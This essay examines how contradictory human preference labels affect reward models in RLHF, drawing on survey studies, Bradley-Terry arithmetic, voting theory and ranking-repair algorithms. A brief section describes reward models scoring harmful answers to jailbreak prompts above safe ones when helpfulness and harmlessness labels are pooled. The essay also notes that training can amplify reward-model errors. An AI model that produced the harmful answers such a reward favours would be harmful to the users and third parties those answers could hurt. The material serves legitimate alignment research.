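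Passing the test shows that a person's choices can be explained without circular preferences, but it doesn't show that she has a stable ranking for a reward model to learn. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice also passes easily, with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

### Choosing and pricing

Some contradictions appear only when the form of the question changes. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates chose between two bets and later put a price on each. One bet had a high chance of winning, such as a 90% chance of $4, and the other had a larger prize, such as a 20% chance of $18. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

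Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for this is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the risk, so a large prize keeps the price high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports the reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so they are not limited to students in a laboratory.

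*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes two ways to interpret the reversals. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If both answers express her preferences, those preferences are circular: she prefers the safer bet to the riskier bet, finds the riskier bet as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 as good as the safer bet. The other interpretation is that her preference depends on how she is asked, so she has no single preference that both methods could reveal.

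A developer who merges ratings and choices into one dataset may therefore add contradictions that neither kind of data contained on its own.

### Similar prompts, different scores

In most AI preference datasets, nobody judges the same thing twice, so we can't check whether people reverse their judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two datasets that allow a check, both of which use scores out of 100. In PRISM, about 1,400 people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were.

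The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored 15 or more points apart:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity (identical = 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
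| Pairs 15 or more points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Both headline rates include differences that may not be contradictions. In PRISM, the two chatbot replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, the replies differed, and one may have deserved a better score. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable. An appendix gives 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs.

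The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. For example, they considered a question about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils more harmful than one about how it records grades. By their definitions, about 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction they had predicted, so the people who gave those scores were probably noticing a real difference.

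The remaining three pairs are better evidence because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words. A person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls in a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Large differences were much less common (5%) for two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied.

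The reactor pair may exaggerate the effect of wording. Its first version mentions ignoring alarms and averaged 80, compared with 65 for the second, so people as a group seem to have found the first more dangerous. A pair about reverse-engineering an app gives clearer evidence. Its two versions averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. The wording greatly affected those people's scores, raising some and lowering others.

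### Answers without a preference behind them

For a stricter check, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical. This left 44 pairs of scores at least 15 points apart. One person typed "Hello" three times, received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers call such scores non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone who has no preference on the matter. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change greatly when the form includes an "I don't know" option.

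A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked. People have relevant values, but which ones they apply depends on what comes to mind. For example, one person scored a chatbot's neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater may have been thinking of fairness the first time and evasiveness the second. In psychology, the standard example of this sensitivity is that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate.

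Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to misreading or confusion. In one of these, someone gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. In the last case, one person gave scores of 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person. The researchers interpreted this as a genuine view that had not yet settled.

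These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because the researchers classified only cases that had already met the test for inconsistency. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this follows largely from how they defined the category. And because PRISM scores come from live conversations, the same reply may be better in one conversation than in another.

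### Contradictions that don't cancel out

People's inconsistencies in PluriHarms seem to skew toward lower harm scores, so averaging over many people would not remove them as it would random ones. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

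Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But the scale may account for part of the correlation. A rater who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to vary, so she will look consistent whether or not she reads carefully. A filter for consistency would then favour severe raters over lenient ones, some of whom may have stable views. It is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models, as the researchers acknowledge, but a developer's decision whether to filter could determine almost one in five harm verdicts.

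Inconsistent raters are also hard to identify in advance. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation between raters. Inconsistencies persisted even among raters who had passed attention checks.

### Asking again three days later

A retest avoids having to decide which prompts are similar. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a retest of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them.

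 The main study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| First answer | Same preference on the retest | Rate |
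|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Agreement of 68% is further from guessing than it may sound. In a simple model that ignores ties, a person picks her usual answer with probability p each time she sees a pair. Two of her answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8, so about one label in five goes against her usual answer. For slight preferences, p is about 0.71.

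Ten people are too few to support many firm conclusions. The 15-percentage-point difference between slight and strong preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers still tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference, which left 291 of the 673 judgements that were not ties.

### Moral choices over two weeks

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates of reversal in choices about who should receive a kidney. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions over as long as two weeks. The design was similar to that of a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues, which tested the stability of such choices with fewer than 50 participants.

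In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients sometimes swapped between sides of the screen. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less stable when the facts were more evenly balanced.

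Carelessness does not explain this pattern well. People who took longer to answer or weighed more of the facts gave somewhat less stable answers, and the 404 people had passed all the attention checks.

Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting changes by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 new pairs of patients. The predictions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people changed far more than others. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures considerably changed how much weight they gave to different facts from session to session.

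In three of four cases, a model trained on one of this group's sessions made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. Random slips alone would produce a steady error rate, so the rise suggests that these people were deciding differently by the end. It is not independent proof, though, because the researchers had put people in this group partly for changing between sessions.

Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. Many of the most stable participants relied more and more on the one fact they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the others. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

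### Four reasons for a reversal

A labeller who prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday may have been careless, had no preference, built a different preference each time, or changed her mind. Each possibility calls for a different response:

| Reason | Likely pattern over many repeats | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Mistakes even where one answer is plainly better | Discard the label, or fix the form |
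| No preference | Random answers, even with identical wording | Record that there is no preference |
| Preference built on the spot | Answers that shift with wording, order or context | Vary the wording, and treat any overall leaning as weak |
| Change of mind | Steady answers, then a switch, then steady answers | Follow the later answer |

Two labels cannot show which pattern a person fits. Repeating the question more times helps, especially when some repeats are close together. If a person contradicts herself within half an hour, she has probably not revised her values. If she is consistent within each session but differs between sessions, she is more likely to have changed her mind. Varying the wording helps to detect preferences formed on the spot, though Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a very unstable preference can look exactly like no preference.

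A reward model can accommodate contradictory labels by treating each reversal as a matter of probability. If a labeller prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, a reward that puts A modestly ahead describes her fairly, provided the contexts bring out different things she really cares about. This works less well if she prefers A because it appeared first, since the reward model may then learn a preference that comes from the screen layout.

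Repeated checks also miss consistent differences in how labellers understand the question. If one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each can be consistent while they disagree about every answer. Someone has to ask them what they meant by "helpful" to discover the difference.

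## What a reward model learns from contradictory labels

Developers usually skip that conversation and fit a single reward to everyone's pooled labels, contradictions included. The easiest way to see what happens to the contradictions is to fit the Bradley-Terry formula to one cycle by hand.

### Fitting rewards to a cycle

Suppose labellers compare three answers to the same prompt, with 100 comparisons of each pair. They choose A over B 70 times, B over C 70 times, and C over A 70 times. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, because each wins 70 comparisons against one rival and 30 against the other. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if the labellers had tossed a coin for every choice.

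Now suppose the developers collect only 10 comparisons of C and A. The best rewards become 0.63 for A, 0 for B and −0.63 for C. As with a single pair, the rewards settle where the forces from the labels balance. The net force from a pair is the number of comparisons multiplied by the difference between the recorded share and the predicted one. The gap of 0.63 between A and B predicts that A wins 65% of the time, but labellers chose A 70% of the time, so those 100 comparisons push A up with a force of 100 × (0.70 − 0.65), or about 5. The gap of 1.26 between A and C predicts that A wins 78% of the time, but labellers chose A only 30% of the time, so those 10 comparisons push A down with a force of 10 × (0.78 − 0.30), also about 5. The model's prediction for A and C is far off, but 10 comparisons are too few to correct it.

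| Comparisons of A–B, B–C, C–A | Fitted order | Prediction for the rare pair | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | All equal | – | – |
| 100, 100, 10 | A, B, C | A over C, 78% | 30% |
| 10, 100, 100 | B, C, A | B over A, 78% | 30% |
| 100, 10, 100 | C, A, B | C over B, 78% | 30% |

The labellers' preferences are the same in every row. In the last three rows, the reward gives a clear, non-circular ranking, but the top-ranked option depends entirely on which pair the developers asked about least.

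Real datasets often cover pairs of answers unevenly. Even InstructGPT's full rankings are missing some pairs, since OpenAI dropped the ties. A dataset with two answers per prompt leaves out far more, because nobody compares either answer with the many others the trained model could give.

### Win rates and the Borda count

At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which explains the table. When C and A are compared 10 times, A wins 73 of its 110 comparisons (66%), B wins 100 of 200 (50%) and C wins 37 of 110 (34%). A comes first because it is rarely compared with C, the only answer that usually beats it.

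When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers in the same order as these win rates. If A has a higher reward than B, the formula gives A a better chance than B against every other answer and a more than even chance against B. A's predicted number of wins is therefore higher, and since predicted and actual totals match, A must have won more often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the two orders match for unlimited labels on randomly drawn pairs, with rewards free to take any value. Voting theorists call the average win rate the Borda count.

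The Borda count can rank an answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose six of ten labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by six votes to four, for 12 wins out of 20. B loses to A by four to six but beats C by ten to zero, for 14 wins. The fitted reward puts B first and predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B. If the developers had left C out, A would have come first. So the ranking of two good answers can depend on which weak answer the developers included.

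B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers never chose this voting rule, which came with the fitting formula, and labellers who understand it can exploit it. If the six who favour A claim to prefer C to B, then B drops to 8 wins, C rises to 10, and A comes first with 12. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that anyone who labels data for RLHF has this incentive to misreport.

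### Cycles from consistent people

A cycle in the data doesn't mean that any labeller has circular preferences. Take three people with perfectly consistent rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three labelers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If developers pool the labels without recording names, the result is identical to the labels of one confused person who makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time, or of the student whose ranking of meeting places changed with the day of the week. The reward model receives the same numbers in all three cases, so it learns the same rewards.

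The three rows could also be rankings of A, B and C on three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. A labeller who always picks the answer that wins on more criteria would then have circular preferences. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace circular preferences to inconsistent judgements on a single criterion and to merging several criteria into one verdict. They studied language models acting as judges and found that asking the judge about each criterion separately reduced cycles but did not eliminate them.

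Majority cycles may be hard to avoid in large datasets. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. This can't hold for every set of answers, because with three answers and people who rank them at random, the probability stays below 9% however many people take part. But it rises with the number of answers, and a chatbot can give a practically unlimited number of answers to a prompt. Cycles among poor answers do little harm because a trained model will avoid all of those answers, so cycles matter most among the answers ranked near the top.

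### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, her mood, the date, or the instructions she was following. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on its customers' labels, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant. This saves the richer students a few seconds of reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

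Suppose 80% of the students are richer and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while each poorer student gains 10. The average student gains 1.2 points, yet the labels go four to one against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Comparisons therefore give extreme preferences less weight, which can help when a small group of fanatics cares intensely about an answer that everyone else finds mildly worse.

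They also tested hidden context on real labels. Anthropic had published a dataset in which labellers chose the more helpful answer in one group of comparisons and the less harmful answer in another. The researchers trained one reward model on each group and a third on both together, with no indication of which criterion the labeller had used. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into producing harmful content. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

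| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Each set of labels may have been reasonable by its own instructions, but refusing a dangerous request is harmless and unhelpful, so the two sets contradict each other on these prompts. Fitting one model to both sets produced a tradeoff between them, though no one had decided how much harm a helpful answer should be allowed to do.

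Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. An answer that labellers judge by conflicting standards gets a wide range. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that labellers were answering different questions. In another version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. This assumes caution is the right response to disagreement. It suits dangerous requests better than questions about the Pell Grant, where a cautious score could penalize information that poorer students need.

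### Near-certain preferences

Labels on which nearly everyone agrees can also make the fit unstable. The Bradley-Terry formula calculates every prediction from the same few rewards. For three answers, this means the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. As a result, a small change in one prediction sometimes forces a large change in another. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) worked out when this happens.

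In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, a dataset puts A over B at 99% and B over C at 2%. Training rarely reproduces such figures exactly, so suppose that two reward models learn 98.01% and 99.99% for A over B, and both learn 2% for B over C. The first predicts that people prefer A to C 50% of the time, and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The two models make almost identical predictions for the labelled pairs but very different ones for A and C, which nobody labelled.

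The shape of the formula causes this. Moving a prediction from 50% to 52% takes an extra reward gap of 0.08, but moving it from 98.01% to 99.99% takes an extra 5.3. A hundred labels are too few to reliably distinguish 98.01% from 99.99%. If all 100 labellers choose A, there is no best gap, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The final value then depends on when the developers stop training or how heavily they penalize large rewards.

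Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether a trained language model behaves similarly. They wrote artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third and included no comparisons of the first with the third. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with DPO and asked it 200 times which of two animals it preferred. Fairly small changes in the data could move the model from almost never choosing one animal over another to almost always choosing it. Some of these swings occurred where the formula doesn't predict them, which the researchers suspect was partly due to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. The experiment therefore supports the general worry more than it supports the exact formula.

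The researchers caution that their results don't apply to people whose preferences are circular. But the equation for the odds holds inside any fitted Bradley-Terry model, whatever labels the model was trained on. So a model trained on circular preferences can be unstable in this way, and it also gets at least one pair wrong.

### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

If every labeller prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get a higher reward. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality, or unanimity. A second requirement, pairwise majority consistency, applies only when the majority's choices form a ranking without cycles. The rewards should then reproduce that ranking. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the usual way of fitting rewards can violate both requirements when the reward is linear.

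A linear reward is a weighted sum of an answer's numerical features. Developers fit one when they freeze a language model and train only a final layer on top of it. Ge and colleagues' counterexample has six answers in three nearly identical pairs, and two groups of people who disagree about almost everything. Both groups prefer the same member of one pair, yet the fitted reward ranks the other member higher. This happens even if everyone ranks all the answers and every pair is compared equally often.

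Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs only one person. Suppose a labeller cares about accuracy ten times as much as about detail, and compares three answers:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

She prefers A to C and C to B. If developers limit the overall size of the reward model's weights, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail. Two of her three comparisons involve A, which differs from the other answers mainly in detail, and predicting those two confidently improves the fit far more than correctly predicting the close comparison between B and C. C has slightly less detail than B, so the model ranks it last, even though her labels don't contradict each other.

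Even if developers set no such limit, disagreement between labellers has a similar effect. If some people choose A over B and others choose B over A, a large reward gap fits one side's labels very badly, so training keeps the weights small. The weights then mostly reflect differences between answers that are large or common. As a result, disagreement on one question can lead the reward model to give the higher reward to the answer that everyone rejected on another.

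More flexible rewards help, but only partly. As Ge and colleagues note, Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that the Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity if each answer's reward can take any value. But nobody can label every possible answer, so a reward model has to generalize from features, and then it can violate unanimity again. Hollender and Kraiczy found such violations for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights. They also proved that a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between the compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. Real answers don't meet these conditions, and majority consistency can fail even when they do. These proofs don't establish how often a large reward model violates unanimity.

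*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how much correction a linear reward needs to meet both requirements. Each answer can have its own correction, called slack, and the measure is the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. Suppose length is the only feature, and people like a medium answer best, then a long one, then a short one. A linear reward can favour longer answers or shorter ones, but it cannot put the medium answer first. If the rewards for short, medium and long are 0, 1 and 2, adding 1.001 to the medium answer's reward repairs the order. For a fixed minimum gap between rewards, the total slack needed can grow with the square of the number of answers.

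Slack works only for answers that were in the data, so it can't help score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested it on 500 questions, for each of which five people had ranked four machine-written statements. On its own, the linear part of the new reward contradicted 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit. For unanimous preferences alone, the rates were 0.4% and 2.2%. But they measured these rates on the comparisons used for fitting, and the reward had 768 weights to fit at most 3,000 pairs, so its advantage on new statements could be much smaller.

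Meeting these axioms also does not protect a minority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of Ge and colleagues' example, with 60% of people in one group and 40% in the other. It compares the Bradley-Terry fit with a voting rule that Ge and colleagues designed to satisfy both axioms. As the number of comparisons grew, both methods ranked the smaller group's least favorite answer first.

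### From the reward to the trained model

Because training magnifies small reward gaps, a small accident of sampling can strongly affect which answer the trained model gives. In the cycle described earlier, suppose that the developers have 100 comparisons of A and B, 100 of B and C, and 90 of C and A, and that the language model gave the three answers equally often before training. The shortage of ten comparisons puts A's reward ahead of B's by only 0.029, and B's ahead of C's by the same amount. With OpenAI's penalty of β = 0.02, the ideal trained model gives A 77% of the time, B 18% and C 4%, although labellers preferred C to A by 70 to 30. If a different pair is ten comparisons short, a different answer gets the 77%.

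With exactly 100 comparisons of each pair, the rewards are equal and training leaves the model's original proportions unchanged. The outcome then depends on the text the model learned from earlier, which is just as accidental. A reward model that scores thousands of prompts won't fit three answers this precisely, but its errors on individual answers are probably larger than 0.029, so the example hardly exaggerates how small a difference can change the outcome.

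*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) stresses that the fitted reward is only a stand-in for what people value, and that optimizing it can amplify its errors. Training reinforces high-scoring answers whether they are good or the reward model overrates them.

A model that has settled on one answer is also hard to redirect. The 2026 paper *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* considers a reward that combines several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with fixed weights. It proves that when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak enough, training concentrates on the answer that is best under those weights. If other weights favour a different answer, the trained model does worse under them than a system that generates several answers and then chooses among them. In the experiment with Anthropic's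 labels, the number of comparisons of each kind in the dataset determined the weights. A company that later decides to care more about harm can't just increase that weight in the finished model.

### Which errors average out

A good reply to these concerns is that RLHF works even though labellers have always made mistakes. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model over a hundred times its size, and Zeng and colleagues observe that after this kind of training, language models generally follow instructions well and can avoid toxic replies.

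In theory, a reward model can learn the right order from contradictory labels if the contradictions come from one kind of error. Suppose a labeller always prefers A to B and B to C, but presses the wrong key one time in five. With equal numbers of comparisons, A wins 80% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, so the fitted order is right. The errors shrink the gap in fitted reward between A and B to about 0.97, but this is still nearly 50 times β, so the ideal trained model gives A almost every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result: if the errors in how people perceive the answers are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted order matches the order of average value.

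The condition that every answer gets the same kind of error can easily fail. In an artificial test, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1. Options worth less than 0.8 appeared at their true value, while the rest appeared at double their value or at zero, with equal probability. An option worth 0.79 then beats a random other option 89% of the time, but one worth 0.9 does so only half the time. The fitted rewards followed these win rates, so they ranked options worth 0.8 or more too low. Answers whose quality is hard to judge, such as long mathematical proofs, could be ranked too low for the same reason.

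The reply therefore applies to slips of attention and to guesses by people with no preference, as long as they favour neither side. It also applies to the effects of wording and screen position if developers vary both enough for the effects to cancel out. It doesn't apply to labellers who favour whichever answer comes first, the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, whose harm scores were lower on average, or stable circular preferences like those Tversky looked for. It also doesn't apply to groups of people with different values, or to labels collected under different instructions. Nor does it apply when a labeller changes her mind, because the fit averages her old view with her new one.

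Collecting more labels reduces the first group of errors but not the others. In the balanced cycle, three extra votes for A over B, 73 instead of 70, would make the ideal trained model give A 87% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, chance differences of that relative size become very unlikely. But comparing the three pairs 10,000, 10,000 and 9,000 times gives exactly the same rewards as comparing them 100, 100 and 90 times. If the college-advice company collects ten times as many labels from the same mix of customers, it will estimate their average win rates more precisely, but its chatbot will still leave out the Pell Grant.

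## Repair by changing the fewest comparisons

If more labels won't remove a contradiction, developers can edit the labels before fitting a reward to them. But fixing contradictions one at a time may achieve nothing. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* quotes an example by AI risk researcher Katja Grace. Someone likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. She notices that she wavers between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but her preferences are still circular.

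A repair therefore has to consider all the comparisons together. The simplest proposal is to find the consistent ranking that contradicts the fewest of them.

### The nearest ranking

A preference graph shows each option as a point and each preference as an arrow from the preferred option to the other. If a pair has no arrow, the person hasn't ranked it, and if it has arrows in both directions, she finds the two options equally good. A graph is a consistent ranking if every pair has exactly one arrow and no arrows run in a circle. The distance between two graphs is the number of arrows someone would have to add or delete to turn one into the other, so reversing an arrow counts as two edits.

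Take the first four of Tversky's gambles, where A has the largest prize and D the best chance of winning. Suppose someone chooses the larger prize in every pair except A and D, where the difference in chances is easiest to see. She prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, A to C and B to D, but D to A. These preferences contain three circles: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. Only the preference for D over A belongs to all three, so reversing it is the only single change that removes them all, and the resulting ranking is A, B, C, D. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav ran a computer search and found no other ranking as close to the original preferences.

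An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the same answers would give A and B the same reward, because each wins two of its three comparisons. The minimal repair puts A ahead of B because it keeps her preference for A over B and discards her preference for D over A.

A three-way cycle, such as the academic's preferences among her contracts, has three equally good repairs. Of the six possible rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each reverse one of her preferences, and the other three each reverse two.

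*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests treating several best repairs as ballots and combining them with a voting rule. This doesn't help the academic, because her three repairs are the same rankings held by the three people whose majority votes formed a cycle. A majority vote therefore returns her original preferences, and the Borda count gives a three-way tie.

When some comparisons are missing, there can be many more equally good repairs. One of niplav's examples has seven options and seven preferences: a over b, b over c, c over d, c over e, e over f, f over g, and g over b. Reversing any one of the five preferences in the circle b–c–e–f–g removes the circle, but 14 of the 21 pairs have no stated preference, and the repair must order those too. The search found 49 equally good rankings, and five of the seven options come first in at least one of them.

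Filling gaps is a questionable repair. The woman who can't choose between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer may have no preference to recover, and if Thornley is right about incomplete preferences, she has made no mistake. This method still gives her a preference. It also gives one to someone who is indifferent, because its output has no ties.

### Two algorithms with the same output

The most direct algorithm goes through every possible ranking, counts the edits that separate it from the person's graph, and keeps the rankings with the lowest count. There are 120 rankings to check for five options, about 3.6 million for ten, and more than two quintillion for 20.

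A second algorithm first finds every minimum feedback arc set, which is a smallest possible set of arrows whose removal leaves no circles. It then deletes one of these sets and builds a ranking by repeatedly picking an option that no remaining option beats and placing it next. Where several options qualify, it tries each in turn, so it produces every ranking that agrees with the remaining arrows.

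*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that the two algorithms always give the same rankings. The main idea is a count. A ranking of n options always has n(n − 1)/2 arrows. If the person's graph has e arrows and a repair deletes m of them, the repair must then add n(n − 1)/2 − e + m. The total number of edits is

2m + n(n − 1)/2 − e

and everything except m is fixed by the original graph. The fewest edits therefore come from the fewest deletions. The deleted arrows must also break every circle, since adding arrows can't break one. So the deletions in any best repair form a minimum feedback arc set. In the seven-option example, m is 1, and the repair deletes one arrow and adds 15.

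### Why large cases are hard

Slater's problem is a special case of this repair in which every pair has exactly one arrow and the aim is to reach a ranking by reversing as few arrows as possible. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The general repair is at least as hard, because an algorithm that quickly found the best repair of any graph would also solve Slater's problem quickly.

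The difficulty comes partly from the number of circles. Baharev, Schichl and colleagues report in *An Exact Method for the Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem* that this number often grows exponentially even in graphs with few arrows. Their method avoids listing every circle. It finds some circles, works out the smallest set of arrows that breaks them, and checks whether any other circle survives. It adds any survivor it finds to the list and repeats the process until none is left. The final set is the smallest possible, because any set that breaks all the circles must also break the listed ones and so can't be smaller than this one.

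Faster methods may find only a ranking that is close to the best. *Aggregating Inconsistent Information* (Ailon, Charikar and Newman, 2008) gives one for cases where every pair of options has been compared. It picks an option at random, places the options that beat it above it and the rest below, and repeats this within each group. With the four gambles, starting from B or C gives the best repair, which overrules one preference, while starting from A or D gives a ranking that overrules two. On average, the method overrules at most three times as many comparisons as the best ranking.

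*Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking for weighted tournaments* shows that ranking options by how much they win also does fairly well by this standard. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons, so fitting an ordinary reward model already gives a rough version of the repair. But these guarantees limit only how many comparisons a ranking overrules, not how closely it matches the best repair. For example, starting the random method from D puts B first and A last, although the best repair puts A first.

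Preference data usually lacks comparisons for some pairs. In that case, the known guarantees are weaker and get worse as the number of options grows. The computational difficulty matters less for chatbots, because a prompt typically has only a few answers. OpenAI's labellers ranked at most nine answers per prompt, and a computer can check all 362,880 rankings of nine answers. The hard cases arise when developers want one ranking of hundreds of options.

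### How often there is one best repair

To see how often the repair is unique, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* applied it to every possible graph on up to five options and to random samples of larger ones:

| Options | Graphs checked | Share with one best repair | Average number of best repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 512 | 28.1% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16.4% | 4.9 |
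| 5 | 33,554,432 | 9.9% | 9.4 |
| 6 | 90,927 (sample) | 6.2% | 18.1 |
| 7 | 1,580 (sample) | 3.6% | 36.4 |

The average nearly doubles with each extra option. The essay conjectures that it grows without limit but doesn't prove this.

These graphs are arbitrary and don't come from anyone's answers. A pair of options can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, both or neither, and the search counts all four cases equally. On average, then, only half the pairs in a graph have a clear preference, meaning a single arrow. About one in a thousand of the graphs on five options has a clear preference for all ten pairs.

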